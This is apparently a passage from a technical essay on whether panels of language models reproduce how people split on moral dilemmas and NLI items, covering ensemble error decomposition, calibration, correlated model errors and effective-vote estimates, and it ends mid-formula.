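Guessing one half gives an error of 0.25, the same as the figure for the OpenAI models and lower than that of seven of the ten panel members. The panel's error is 0.03 lower than the guess's. On the most divided dilemmas, however, the guess has an error of 0.05, compared with about 0.30 for the panel.

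The models may still have some ability to predict people's answers to the dilemmas, because a model that always picks the majority answer also scores 0.25. The average difference can't distinguish that model from the constant guess, and Russo and colleagues don't report how often the panel's majority matched the human one. But a gain of 0.03 on this measure could come from less extreme vote shares alone, without any improvement in identifying which dilemmas divide people. The results by consensus level are more informative, and there the panel looks much more like the model that always picks the majority answer than like the constant guess.

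The 0.25 is approximate. The guess could score anywhere from 0.20 to 0.30, depending on where the dilemmas lie within each band, so it might beat the panel. The band counts are also as equal as 1,618 dilemmas allow, which is surprising for bands of fixed width. Russo and colleagues may have balanced the sample on purpose. But if the bands are instead fifths of a ranked list, the calculation doesn't hold.

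A slightly better-informed guess, using the community's overall split for every dilemma, would probably beat the panel. The two verdicts make up 63% and 27% of comments in the paper's final dataset, or 70% and 30% after rescaling to total 100%. The larger share blamed the poster according to the conference version, but cleared the poster according to the preprint. The preprint is more plausible, since *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of some seven million earlier verdicts on the subreddit cleared the poster and 36% blamed them. Either way, guessing 70/30 for every dilemma would miss by about 0.16, if the consensus bands are right and lopsided dilemmas lean the same way as close ones. That guess requires one number about the community, which could be estimated from a few hundred verdicts on any of its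 dilemmas.

With consensus levels spread evenly, an estimate that assigned 100% to one randomly chosen commenter's verdict would miss the human share by 0.33 on average, and averaging two commenters' verdicts would miss by 0.23. By this measure, the panel's 32 answers from ten models estimated the human share about as well as two commenters would.

### Differences between what people and models read

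The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. To check that the retellings kept the facts, Russo and colleagues gave 100 people either original or retold dilemmas and asked about details such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. People who read the retellings chose the most common answer among readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time. But the researchers didn't ask anyone for a moral verdict, so the check can't show that people would judge the two versions alike.

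When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a separate model retell posts in the third person, as in the published examples from the Moral Dilemma Dataset, 27.3% of the judging models' verdicts changed. Small edits, such as a different location, changed about 7.5%, no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency. The models chose among five verdicts, so some changes were minor, but across all edit types, 58% of changed verdicts switched the narrator between blamed and cleared. Some of the difference between the panel's judgments and people's may therefore come from the retelling. Adding rounds or models would not necessarily average this out, because every panel member reads the same text.

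The prompt has a similar effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Russo and colleagues always asked for the verdict first, and the same ten models might have given different vote shares if asked for the explanation first.

The filtering also makes the dataset less typical. More than nine in ten retold posts still looked to GPT-4o-mini like posts from the subreddit, so the filter kept only the unusual dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini was also on the panel, so it judged stories it had written and selected. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the model that wrote their retellings out of the judging, because models can favour their own text. It is unknown whether judging its own stories helped GPT-4o-mini reach its score of 0.25.

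### One community's verdicts

Russo and colleagues warn that the subreddit's users are English-speaking, mostly reflect Western norms, and are comfortable discussing private matters in public. A panel that matched these users' judgments perfectly could still be wrong about other people's.

Their verdicts may not be independent either, since commenters can read earlier replies before posting. Chen and colleagues tested how people respond to others' verdicts in an experiment with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from the subreddit. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, then answered again after seeing what share of Reddit users agreed with them. The second time, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of a control group that wasn't shown this share. The figure was 27.3% among those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% among those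 in the majority.

The experiment differs from the subreddit, where people may see other verdicts and read arguments before forming their own. But if commenters drift towards the majority in the same way, 32 verdicts contain less information than 32 independent ones, and the recorded shares are more lopsided than people's private opinions. The panel's votes on divided dilemmas were more lopsided than even the recorded shares, so its distance from private opinion could be larger than 0.30.

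## When an average of models is closer to people than its members

On the Reddit dilemmas, the panel that Russo and colleagues tested missed the human share by 0.22, while its ten members missed it by 0.29 on average. Arithmetic explains part of the difference. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the estimates in it, and the more the estimates differ from one another, the bigger the improvement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out the exact relationship for small neural networks, but it applies to any source of estimates, including language models.

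### The members' error and their disagreement

Let xₘ be the shares of member m's answers that go to each option. A model that always chooses the first of three options has xₘ = (1, 0, 0). The panel's vote shares, v, are the average of these across members. A member's distance from people is then the panel's distance from people plus the member's distance from the panel:

xₘ − h = (v − h) + (xₘ − v)

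Now square both sides, add up over the options and average over the members. The right-hand side becomes two squared terms and a cross term, which is twice the product of v − h and the average of xₘ − v. That average is zero, because the members' distances from their own mean cancel out. The cross term therefore disappears, which leaves

‖v − h‖² = average of ‖xₘ − h‖² − average of ‖xₘ − v‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares over the options. The panel's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the panel mean. Krogh and Vedelsby call the last term the ambiguity, and later authors usually call it diversity.

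In the invented panel of five from earlier, with h = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), four models choose the first option and one chooses the second. The four have a squared error of 0.26 each and the fifth has 0.86, so the average is 0.38. Subtracting the diversity of 0.32 gives the panel's error of 0.06.

Diversity can't be negative, so an equal-weight average is never worse than its members are on average. It is better unless all the members give identical shares, in which case, as Krogh and Vedelsby put it, a million networks hold no more information than one.

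The diversity term doesn't contain h, so an evaluator can calculate it without any human answers. It also sets a minimum for the members' average squared error. For the five models in the example, that minimum is 0.32 whatever people think about the item, because otherwise the panel's own squared error would be negative. Strong disagreement between models therefore proves that some of them are far from the human distribution, but agreement doesn't show that they are close to it, since they could all be wrong in the same way.

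When the members are interchangeable, such as several runs of one model, the formula has a second form. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which studies groups of forecasting agents, splits the average member's error into the square of the members' shared bias and the variance around that bias. Averaging can remove the variance but not the bias, so running the same models for more rounds soon stops helping.

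For real panels the diversity term can be large. Li and colleagues compared the vote shares of 32 models with 100 human answers per item on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The panel's squared error was 0.197 on MNLI, 0.091 on SNLI and 0.048 on αNLI. Their formula for how error changes with panel size implies that the average member's error was about 0.43, 0.27 and 0.13. Pooling therefore removed a little over half of the average member's error on MNLI and about two thirds on the other two parts.

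### Beating the best member

An evaluator who can identify the best member has a higher standard for the panel to meet. The panel beats its best member only if

diversity > average member's error − best member's error

In the panel of five, the diversity is 0.32, well above the right-hand side of 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12, so the panel's average is closer to people than its members are. Whether this happens depends on how people split, which is easiest to see with a yes/no question.

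Suppose 60% of people say yes, three models always say yes, and a fourth always says no. The panel's "yes" share is 75%, which is off by 15 percentage points. The first three models are each off by 40 points and the fourth by 60, for an average of 45. The panel is therefore closer to people than any of its members. The fourth model is the furthest from people, but including it improves the panel's estimate by lowering the "yes" share from 100% to 75%.

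If the fourth model also answers yes, the panel's share of yes answers is 100%. Pooling then doesn't reduce the error, which is 0.40 for the panel and for every member.

Now suppose 95% of people say yes and the fourth model again says no. The panel's share is still 75%, which is off by 0.20. That is better than the average member's error of 0.275, which is high because the dissenter is off by 0.95. But the other three models are each off by only 0.05, so the evaluator would get a much closer estimate by asking one of them.

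| | 60% of people say yes, one model dissents | 60% say yes, no model dissents | 95% say yes, one model dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's "yes" share | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Panel's absolute difference | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average member's absolute difference | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.275 |
| Best member's absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average member's squared error | 0.2100 | 0.1600 | 0.2275 |
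| Diversity | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Panel's squared error | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 |

The squared errors here use only the "yes" share. Counting the "no" share as well would double all of them.

When three of four models say yes, the panel is closer to people than every member is if between 37.5% and 87.5% of people say yes. Outside that range, a single model does better. Whether the panel does better than its members across a dataset therefore depends heavily on the mix of items. Suppose the models voted three to one on every item, and people leaned the same way, splitting either 60/40 or 95/5. Judged by average absolute difference, the panel would beat its best members until more than five in eight items were the lopsided 95/5 kind. ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI parts over-represent contested items, so they are likely to make panels look better than a more typical mix would. Panels would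 do less badly on lopsided items if their models dissented less on them.

An average that is closer to people doesn't guarantee a more accurate majority vote. For example, say 60% of people answer yes on each of three items, and each of three models answers yes on a different item and no on the other two. Each model matches the human majority on one item, but the panel votes two to one for "no" on all three, so its majority vote is always wrong. Yet the panel's "yes" share of 33% is off by 27 percentage points on every item, while a single model is off by 40 points when it answers yes and 60 when it answers no.

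### Diversity has a price

Choosing members that disagree as much as possible may not reduce the panel's error, because replacing a good member with a bad one can increase the average error along with the diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby saw this effect when they trained five networks to reproduce a square wave from 200 examples. They withheld a different 40 examples from each network, which made the networks disagree more but also gave each one less to learn from. The panel's error was about the same as when every network had all 200. In other set-ups the error went up or down.

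Li and colleagues found something similar in language models. They drew thousands of smaller panels from their 32 models and measured how varied the members' errors were, using an index that ignores the size of the errors. On MNLI, the panels with more varied errors were almost always closer to the human distribution, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. On αNLI, the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42, but they rose to between 0.94 and 0.96 when the researchers divided each panel's error by its members' average error. Evidently, the more varied panels on αNLI tended to have members with larger errors, which cancelled much of the benefit of variety.

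When models are about equally accurate, how much each one adds to an average depends on how much it differs from the others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts from five models on 113 yes/no questions about world events. Their score gives 0 points for always answering 50% and 100 points for perfect foresight. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts between the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster on its own, but excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, more than excluding any other model. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

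These differences are small for a test of only 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the ranking may not hold on other questions. They also scored the forecasts against whether events happened, not against human judgments. The study therefore shows that a diverse panel can forecast better, but not that its spread matches the spread of human opinion.

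### Absolute difference needs members on both sides

Russo and colleagues measured absolute differences, for which the guarantee is weaker. Suppose 60% of people say yes and four models have "yes" shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.85, which is off by 0.25. The members are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which also averages 0.25, so the panel is no closer than its average member by absolute difference. By squared error it is closer, at 0.0625 compared with an average of 0.075 for the members.

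Averaging cancels members' errors only when they are in opposite directions. The panel's absolute difference is the size of the average signed error, while the average member's is the average size of those errors. The first is smaller only if some members overestimate the human share and others underestimate it. Larrick and Soll call this bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), and report that people often wrongly believe an average of two judges is no more accurate than the average judge. The same holds for total variation with three or more options, where the panel is closer to people than its average member if members fall on both sides of the human share for at least one option.

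Models that always repeat their answer meet this condition whenever they disagree on a yes/no item. A model that always says yes overestimates any human share of yes answers below 100%, and one that always says no underestimates any share above 0%. Models whose answers vary from run to run can disagree without bracketing the human share, as the four above do. The gain of 0.07 over the average member in Russo and colleagues' results must have come from dilemmas where some models were more lenient than the commenters and others were harsher.

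The guarantee that a panel is never worse than its average member holds for any convex measure, meaning one where the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors. Squared error, total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence are all convex. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact formula to a wider family of measures that includes Kullback-Leibler. In the Kullback-Leibler version, however, the panel's estimate is a rescaled geometric mean of its members' probabilities, not an ordinary average. This works poorly for vote shares, because a single member that never chooses an option would reduce the panel's share for that option to zero.

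### Pooling adds spread to every item

Here, the spread of yes/no answers means their variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers. As with the kidney choices, a pool's spread is the average spread within its members plus the variance between them. That variance is the diversity term, so a pool's spread exceeds its members' average spread by the same amount that its squared error falls below their average squared error.

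A pool's answers are therefore at least as spread out as its members' answers are on average, whether or not people disagree. The pool can still be less spread out than its most variable member. For example, a model that answers yes half the time and no half the time has a spread of 0.25, but pooling it with one that always answers yes gives a "yes" share of 0.75 and a spread of 0.1875.

In the yes/no cases, each model always repeats its answer, so its spread is zero. If one model in four gives the opposite answer, the panel's spread is 0.1875. When 60% of people say yes, their spread is 0.24, so the panel's spread is closer to theirs than any single model's, but still too narrow. When 95% say yes, people's spread is only 0.0475, and the panel's is much too wide.

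Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) prove a related result for forecasts in general. They suggest that the spread added by averaging helps explain why it works well in practice, since individual forecasts are often too narrow. This fits language models, whose repeated answers are usually much less varied than people's. The added spread does harm when every member already has the right spread, because their average then has too much. If every member has too much spread to begin with, no choice of weights can correct it.

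### Averaging calibrated forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. For human distributions, the event is that a randomly chosen person says yes, so a model is calibrated if an average of 70% of people say yes to the items where its "yes" share is 70%. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and under-confident, with probabilities too close to the middle.

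For example, suppose two features affect people's answers, and each is present in half of the items, independently of the other. Everyone says yes when both are present, half do when only one is, and nobody does when neither is. One model uses only the first feature. It estimates 75% when that feature is present and 25% when it isn't, which are the correct averages for those two groups of items. A second model does the same with the second feature, so both models are calibrated. When both features are present, each model estimates 75%, and so does their average, but everyone says yes. The average is too low because each model uses only half of the evidence, and averaging their estimates doesn't add that evidence together.

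The pooled estimate is still closer to people's judgments than each model's estimate is. Each model is off by 0.25 on every item. The average is right on the half of the items that have one feature and off by 0.25 on the rest, so its squared error is half that of each model. A panel can therefore be less well calibrated than its members and have a smaller distributional error.

Ranjan and Gneiting correct for this by transforming the pooled average, which can move it back towards 0% or 100%. In the example, moving 75% to 100% and 25% to 0% would make the estimate perfect. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) notes that under-confidence grows as forecasters become more diverse, and proposes leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

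Pushing shares outwards or dropping dissenting members could make most current panels less accurate on divided items. The panel in Russo and colleagues' study typically voted something like 80/20 where people split about evenly, so either remedy would increase its error. Under-confidence becomes more likely than over-confidence if the panel's members already estimate human shares well, for example after training on human distributions. An evaluator who has some human answers can check which problem a panel has by comparing its shares with the human ones, separately for divided and lopsided items.

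### Whether models differ as people do

Averaging brings a panel closer to people than its average member is, no matter why the members differ. This would happen even if the models disagreed at random, so it is not evidence that they differ from one another in the ways people do.

Mixing one model's constant "yes" in equal parts with a 50/50 guess gives a "yes" share of 75% on every item, the same as the three-to-one panel's. A real panel can improve on this only if its models disagree more on the items where people are more divided. Suppose four models split three to one on an item where 60% of people say "yes", but all say "yes" on an item where 95% of people do. The panel's errors would be 0.15 and 0.05, while the mixture's would be 0.15 and 0.20. Researchers disagree about whether there is any reason to expect models to split where people do.

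An average of models may be closer to people than its members are because differences in training can lead models to reflect different people's views. Models learn from text written by people who disagree, and developers choose different texts and then train the models further in different ways. According to *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), some of the resulting differences follow familiar human divisions. The study compared the moral assessments in a range of models' descriptions of politically prominent people, written in the six official languages of the United Nations. The assessments differed between models from different regions, and American models differed from one another over progressive values. If this is typical, adding models from more places should bring in more of the views that people hold.

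*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) makes a related argument, that models trained on different texts and at different scales fail on different questions, so another model in the pool may give an answer that one misses. This supports using a panel to find the right answer. But for a panel to match a 60/40 split in human judgments, about 40% of its models have to give the minority answer.

Sceptics reply that models differ because of training choices, whereas people differ because of their lives and values. Even where a model does reflect its creators' outlook, an equal-weight panel counts it the same as any other model, regardless of how many people share that outlook. It is also uncertain whether models reflect their creators' outlook. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no statistically significant association between a model's region and its political orientation, though it could have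 missed a modest one. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models interpret conditional sentences and found that accuracy varied widely between models but didn't depend on whether they were open-source or proprietary. The study attributes the differences mostly to each model's own mixture of training data, internal representations and fine-tuning. Judgments from a panel of such models would vary, but there would be no particular reason for them to vary in the same way as people's.

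The strongest evidence for the sceptics is how alike models' values are. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel advice. The replies differed in whether they reflected secular or traditional values, or whether they stressed self-expression or security. In every country, substantial numbers of people favoured each of the four combinations. The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies in English, and almost all were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the people had values within the range the models covered.

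The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat because people's average scores contain more random variation. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, while each model answered all of them. But chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way. Zhang and colleagues think that the models have learned about other values, but that their default answers don't reflect them. If so, a panel that samples default answers would miss those values however many models it had.

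Evidence from open-ended questions falls in between. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 23 open-weight models to measure how similar answers to the same question were, in 13 languages. Average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.857 between answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half of the gap between one model and people. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, hoped that differences in training would let a pool of models match human variety in a word-listing task, but the pool fell short. Both results concern the amount of variety, and a panel could match people on that while varying on different items than people do.

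Training differences can produce a human-like split among models without any resemblance between models and people. Suppose each model learns from its training text roughly what share of people would say yes to each item, differences in training shift that estimate slightly up or down, and the model always gives whichever answer is above 50%. On items where people are almost evenly divided, these small shifts would lead some models to answer yes and others no, while nearly all models would give the same answer on items where most people agree.

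The shares would match people's only if the shifts happened to be the right size. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, 84% of models would say yes on an item where 60% of people do, and virtually all models would on an item where 95% of people do. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the figures would be 63% and 93%, very close to the shares among people. Nothing in how developers train models ties the size of these shifts to how much people disagree.

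If models differ in the ways people do, the share of people giving an answer on a divided item should usually fall between the members' figures. The panel's answers should also vary more on items where people's answers vary more, and adding models from new regions or developers should keep bringing the panel's vote shares closer to people's. If the differences are accidents of training, models should often lean the same way on items that divide people and sometimes split on items that don't. New members would then mostly repeat the panel's existing errors, so errors would be correlated between models.

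## How shared errors limit what a panel adds

Adding a model to a panel helps only if its errors differ from those of the existing members. Two studies of ChaosNLI measure how much models' errors differ. One estimates how many independent voters a panel is equivalent to, and the other how many randomly chosen people. For panels of 9 and 32 models, both estimates are between about two and four.

### The jury theorem

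Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and among nine, 90%.

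Panel members answer in separate conversations, so they can't influence one another. Their errors can still be correlated, because the same causes can affect all of them. For human voters, these causes include shared evidence and ways of thinking. For language models, the obvious candidates are overlapping training text, similar training methods and the wording of the item.

Looking only at items where those common causes are the same can restore independence, but the other premise, that each model is more likely to be right than wrong, may then fail. On a misleading item, each model might be right only 30% of the time, and a majority of nine independent models would then be right only about 10% of the time.

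The theorem also covers only the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people say yes to an item, and each model independently says yes with a probability of 90%. As more models join the panel, its majority answer becomes almost certain to match the human majority, but its share of yes votes approaches 90%. Even if models were independent, then, adding more would reduce the random variation in their vote shares without making those shares match the human ones.

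### Effective votes

Score each member 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. If the scores of all k members have variance s², and the average correlation between pairs of members is r, then the variance of the panel's share of wrong votes is

s² [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

For n independent voters it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

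In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli, who also ran the earlier study of how many annotators each item needs, applies this formula from survey sampling to nine language models. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, their average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel had

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes

As the number of models k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here. Adding more models with the same average correlation r could never take the panel past that limit. Five of the nine models provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four add only 0.22.

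The nine models were wrong on about 32% of items on average. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.391 means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong 59% of the time.

Ignoring the correlation between judges makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompts) to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which makes ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones. The researchers then tested whether the judges significantly favoured the replies that the dataset marks as better. In up to 28% of samples, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant preference, while a test that treated each pair of replies as one observation did not.

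Effective votes don't measure accuracy. On 400 of these pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 and therefore only 1.41 effective votes, but their majority was right 93% of the time. The ten open-weight judges had 3.75 effective votes, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong.

How often a panel's majority is right can vary even when each member's accuracy and the correlation between each pair's errors are fixed. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the items and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be right on a quarter of the items and exactly two wrong on each of the rest, with each pair wrong together equally often. The majority would then be right on only 25% of items. Alternatively, all three could be wrong on a quarter of the items and exactly one wrong on each of the rest, which would make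 the majority right on 75%.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong together. In one set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on the same 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the average correlation.

Squared error in the vote shares, by contrast, depends only on the size of each member's error and on how pairs of members err together. It is the same in both versions of the three-model example. Correlations between pairs are therefore more useful for studying whether vote shares match human shares than for predicting whether the majority is right.

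### Nine models on ChaosNLI

Kohli's panel consisted of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave a hard label for 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, at a temperature of 0. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority label of the 100 people who had labeled the item.

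To estimate how well independent voters would do, Kohli recorded how often each model gave each possible answer, given the correct one, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then used those frequencies to simulate nine independent votes per item. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot replies with one known to be better.

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
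|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel's majority was 7 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated independent voters. The best member was about as accurate as the panel on MNLI and more accurate on the other three datasets, but an evaluator would need human answers to identify it. Weighting the votes or removing members recovered little of the lost accuracy.

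On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect all nine to be right on about 29 items and all nine to be wrong on fewer than one.

Nie and colleagues' second group of 100 people matched the first group's majority on 86% of MNLI items, so the simulated 94% is not a realistic target. The real panel falls about 14 points short of the second group's result, compared with 22 points short of the simulated one.

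Some of the shared errors also reflect real disagreement among people. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, no answer had the support of half the annotators. Across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators chose the panel's answer.

Human disagreement doesn't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

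Choosing models from different companies helped little. Two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, and two from different families 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest correlation that Kohli reports was also between families, at 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout.

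Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered increased the correlation to 0.456, reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. The earlier noodle study found that reasoning moved models' answers further from people's, and Kohli's result suggests it can also make different models more alike.

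### Distance from the human shares

Kohli also compared the panel's vote shares with the human shares on MNLI. Total variation distance averaged 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the most divided third.

Some of this increase would occur with human voters too, because a few votes estimate an even split less precisely than a lopsided one. The votes of nine random people would be an average distance of about 0.13 from the full human distribution on an item that splits 80/15/5, and 0.17 on an item that splits 50/40/10. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the rise from 0.19 to 0.35.

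On the invented 80/15/5 item, four random people would average 0.20, close to the panel's result on the least divided items. On the invented 50/40/10 item, two random people would average 0.35, the same as the panel's result on the most divided items. The nine models therefore do perhaps as well as four random people where people mostly agree, and as well as two where they don't.

### Shared errors in other tasks

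*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

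Even people's wrong answers would overlap more than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But some of the overlap between models was too large for that to explain. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Errors also overlapped more between more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

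The errors of the best available models may therefore not be very independent. Part of the pattern could come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two perfect models would both be marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. But Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models on these pairs barely changed when they adjusted for how difficult the open-weight judges found each pair.

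In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. The models chose the better reply, or declared a tie, on five criteria, including truthfulness and naturalness. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best five models agreed more with one another (0.46) than with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%.

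On 8.9% of comparisons, all five models gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In most of these cases, the models preferred one reply and the annotator saw a tie. Models from the same family agreed with each other (0.30) about as much as models from different families did (0.29). A majority vote of the best five models scored 48.9 on the benchmark's measure of agreement with people, slightly below the best single model's 49.4.

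Only one person annotated each comparison in *PRIMEAPE*, so many people might have agreed with the five models on some of that 8.9%. The result is strong evidence that models resemble one another, but weaker evidence that their shared verdicts are unusual among people.

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data for online shops, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every one of its members. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best three-model jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Correlated errors limit the gain from pooling, but the gain also depends on how the best member compares with the others.

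### How many people a panel is worth

Li and colleagues compare a panel's squared error with the (1 − Σhᵢ²)/n expected from n randomly chosen people. Let J be the average of 1 − Σhᵢ² across items, and E the panel's average squared error. The panel's *human-equivalent size* is then

J / E

For the item with h = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), J is 0.54. If all the models choose the first option, the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the panel is worth 0.54/0.26 = 2.1 human answers. If seven of nine models choose the first option and two choose the second, the squared error falls to 0.048, and the panel is worth about 11.

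The unanimous panel is worth more than one person because the most common answer is a better estimate than a randomly chosen person's answer. On a yes/no item with consensus level c, the majority answer alone is worth c/(1 − c) people, which is 1 person on an even split, 1.5 on a 60/40 split and 9 on a 90/10 split. A panel of 32 models that all give the majority answer is worth no more than one model that gives it.

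Li and colleagues tested a panel of 32 models on ChaosNLI. The models came from ten companies and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panel's human-equivalent size was 2.30 on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.45 on αNLI. If further models made errors of similar magnitude and correlation, adding them could never raise these sizes above 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66, and doubling the panel to 64 models would add only 0.04 to 0.12.

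The study's variance figures can also be used to estimate how much a single model's error varies from item to item. On MNLI, J is 0.454 and the panel's squared error is 0.197. A constant lean towards some labels across the dataset accounts for 11.3% of that error, which leaves 0.175 that varies from item to item. Averaging the 32 models reduced the item-to-item variance to 43.8% of the single-model average, so that average was 0.175/0.438 = 0.399.

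A model's total error also includes its constant lean, so the average member's error is at least 0.399. An average single model is therefore worth at most 0.454/0.399 = 1.14 people on MNLI. The same calculation gives at most 1.33 on SNLI and 1.24 on αNLI. Including the constant leans lowers the estimates to about 1.05, 1.26 and 1.23.

The same figures determine the average error of smaller panels drawn at random from the 32 models. On MNLI, a panel of m models has an average squared error of about 0.189 + 0.244/m. Adding models reduces only the second term, because the first comes from errors the models share.

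| Human-equivalent size | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average model | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Five models | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Nine models | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| All 32 models | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Ceiling | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |

A panel's pooled answers are worth answers from roughly two to three times as many people as an average single model's, and most of that gain comes from the first five models. These figures are averages over random panels, so a well-chosen panel can do better, as Li and colleagues found when they searched for one.

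### The same scale for a constant guess

A human-equivalent size of 2.30 may sound useful, but a guess that ignores the items can do almost as well. Suppose an evaluator gives each of L options an equal share on every item. The average squared error of this guess is

(1 − J) − 1/L

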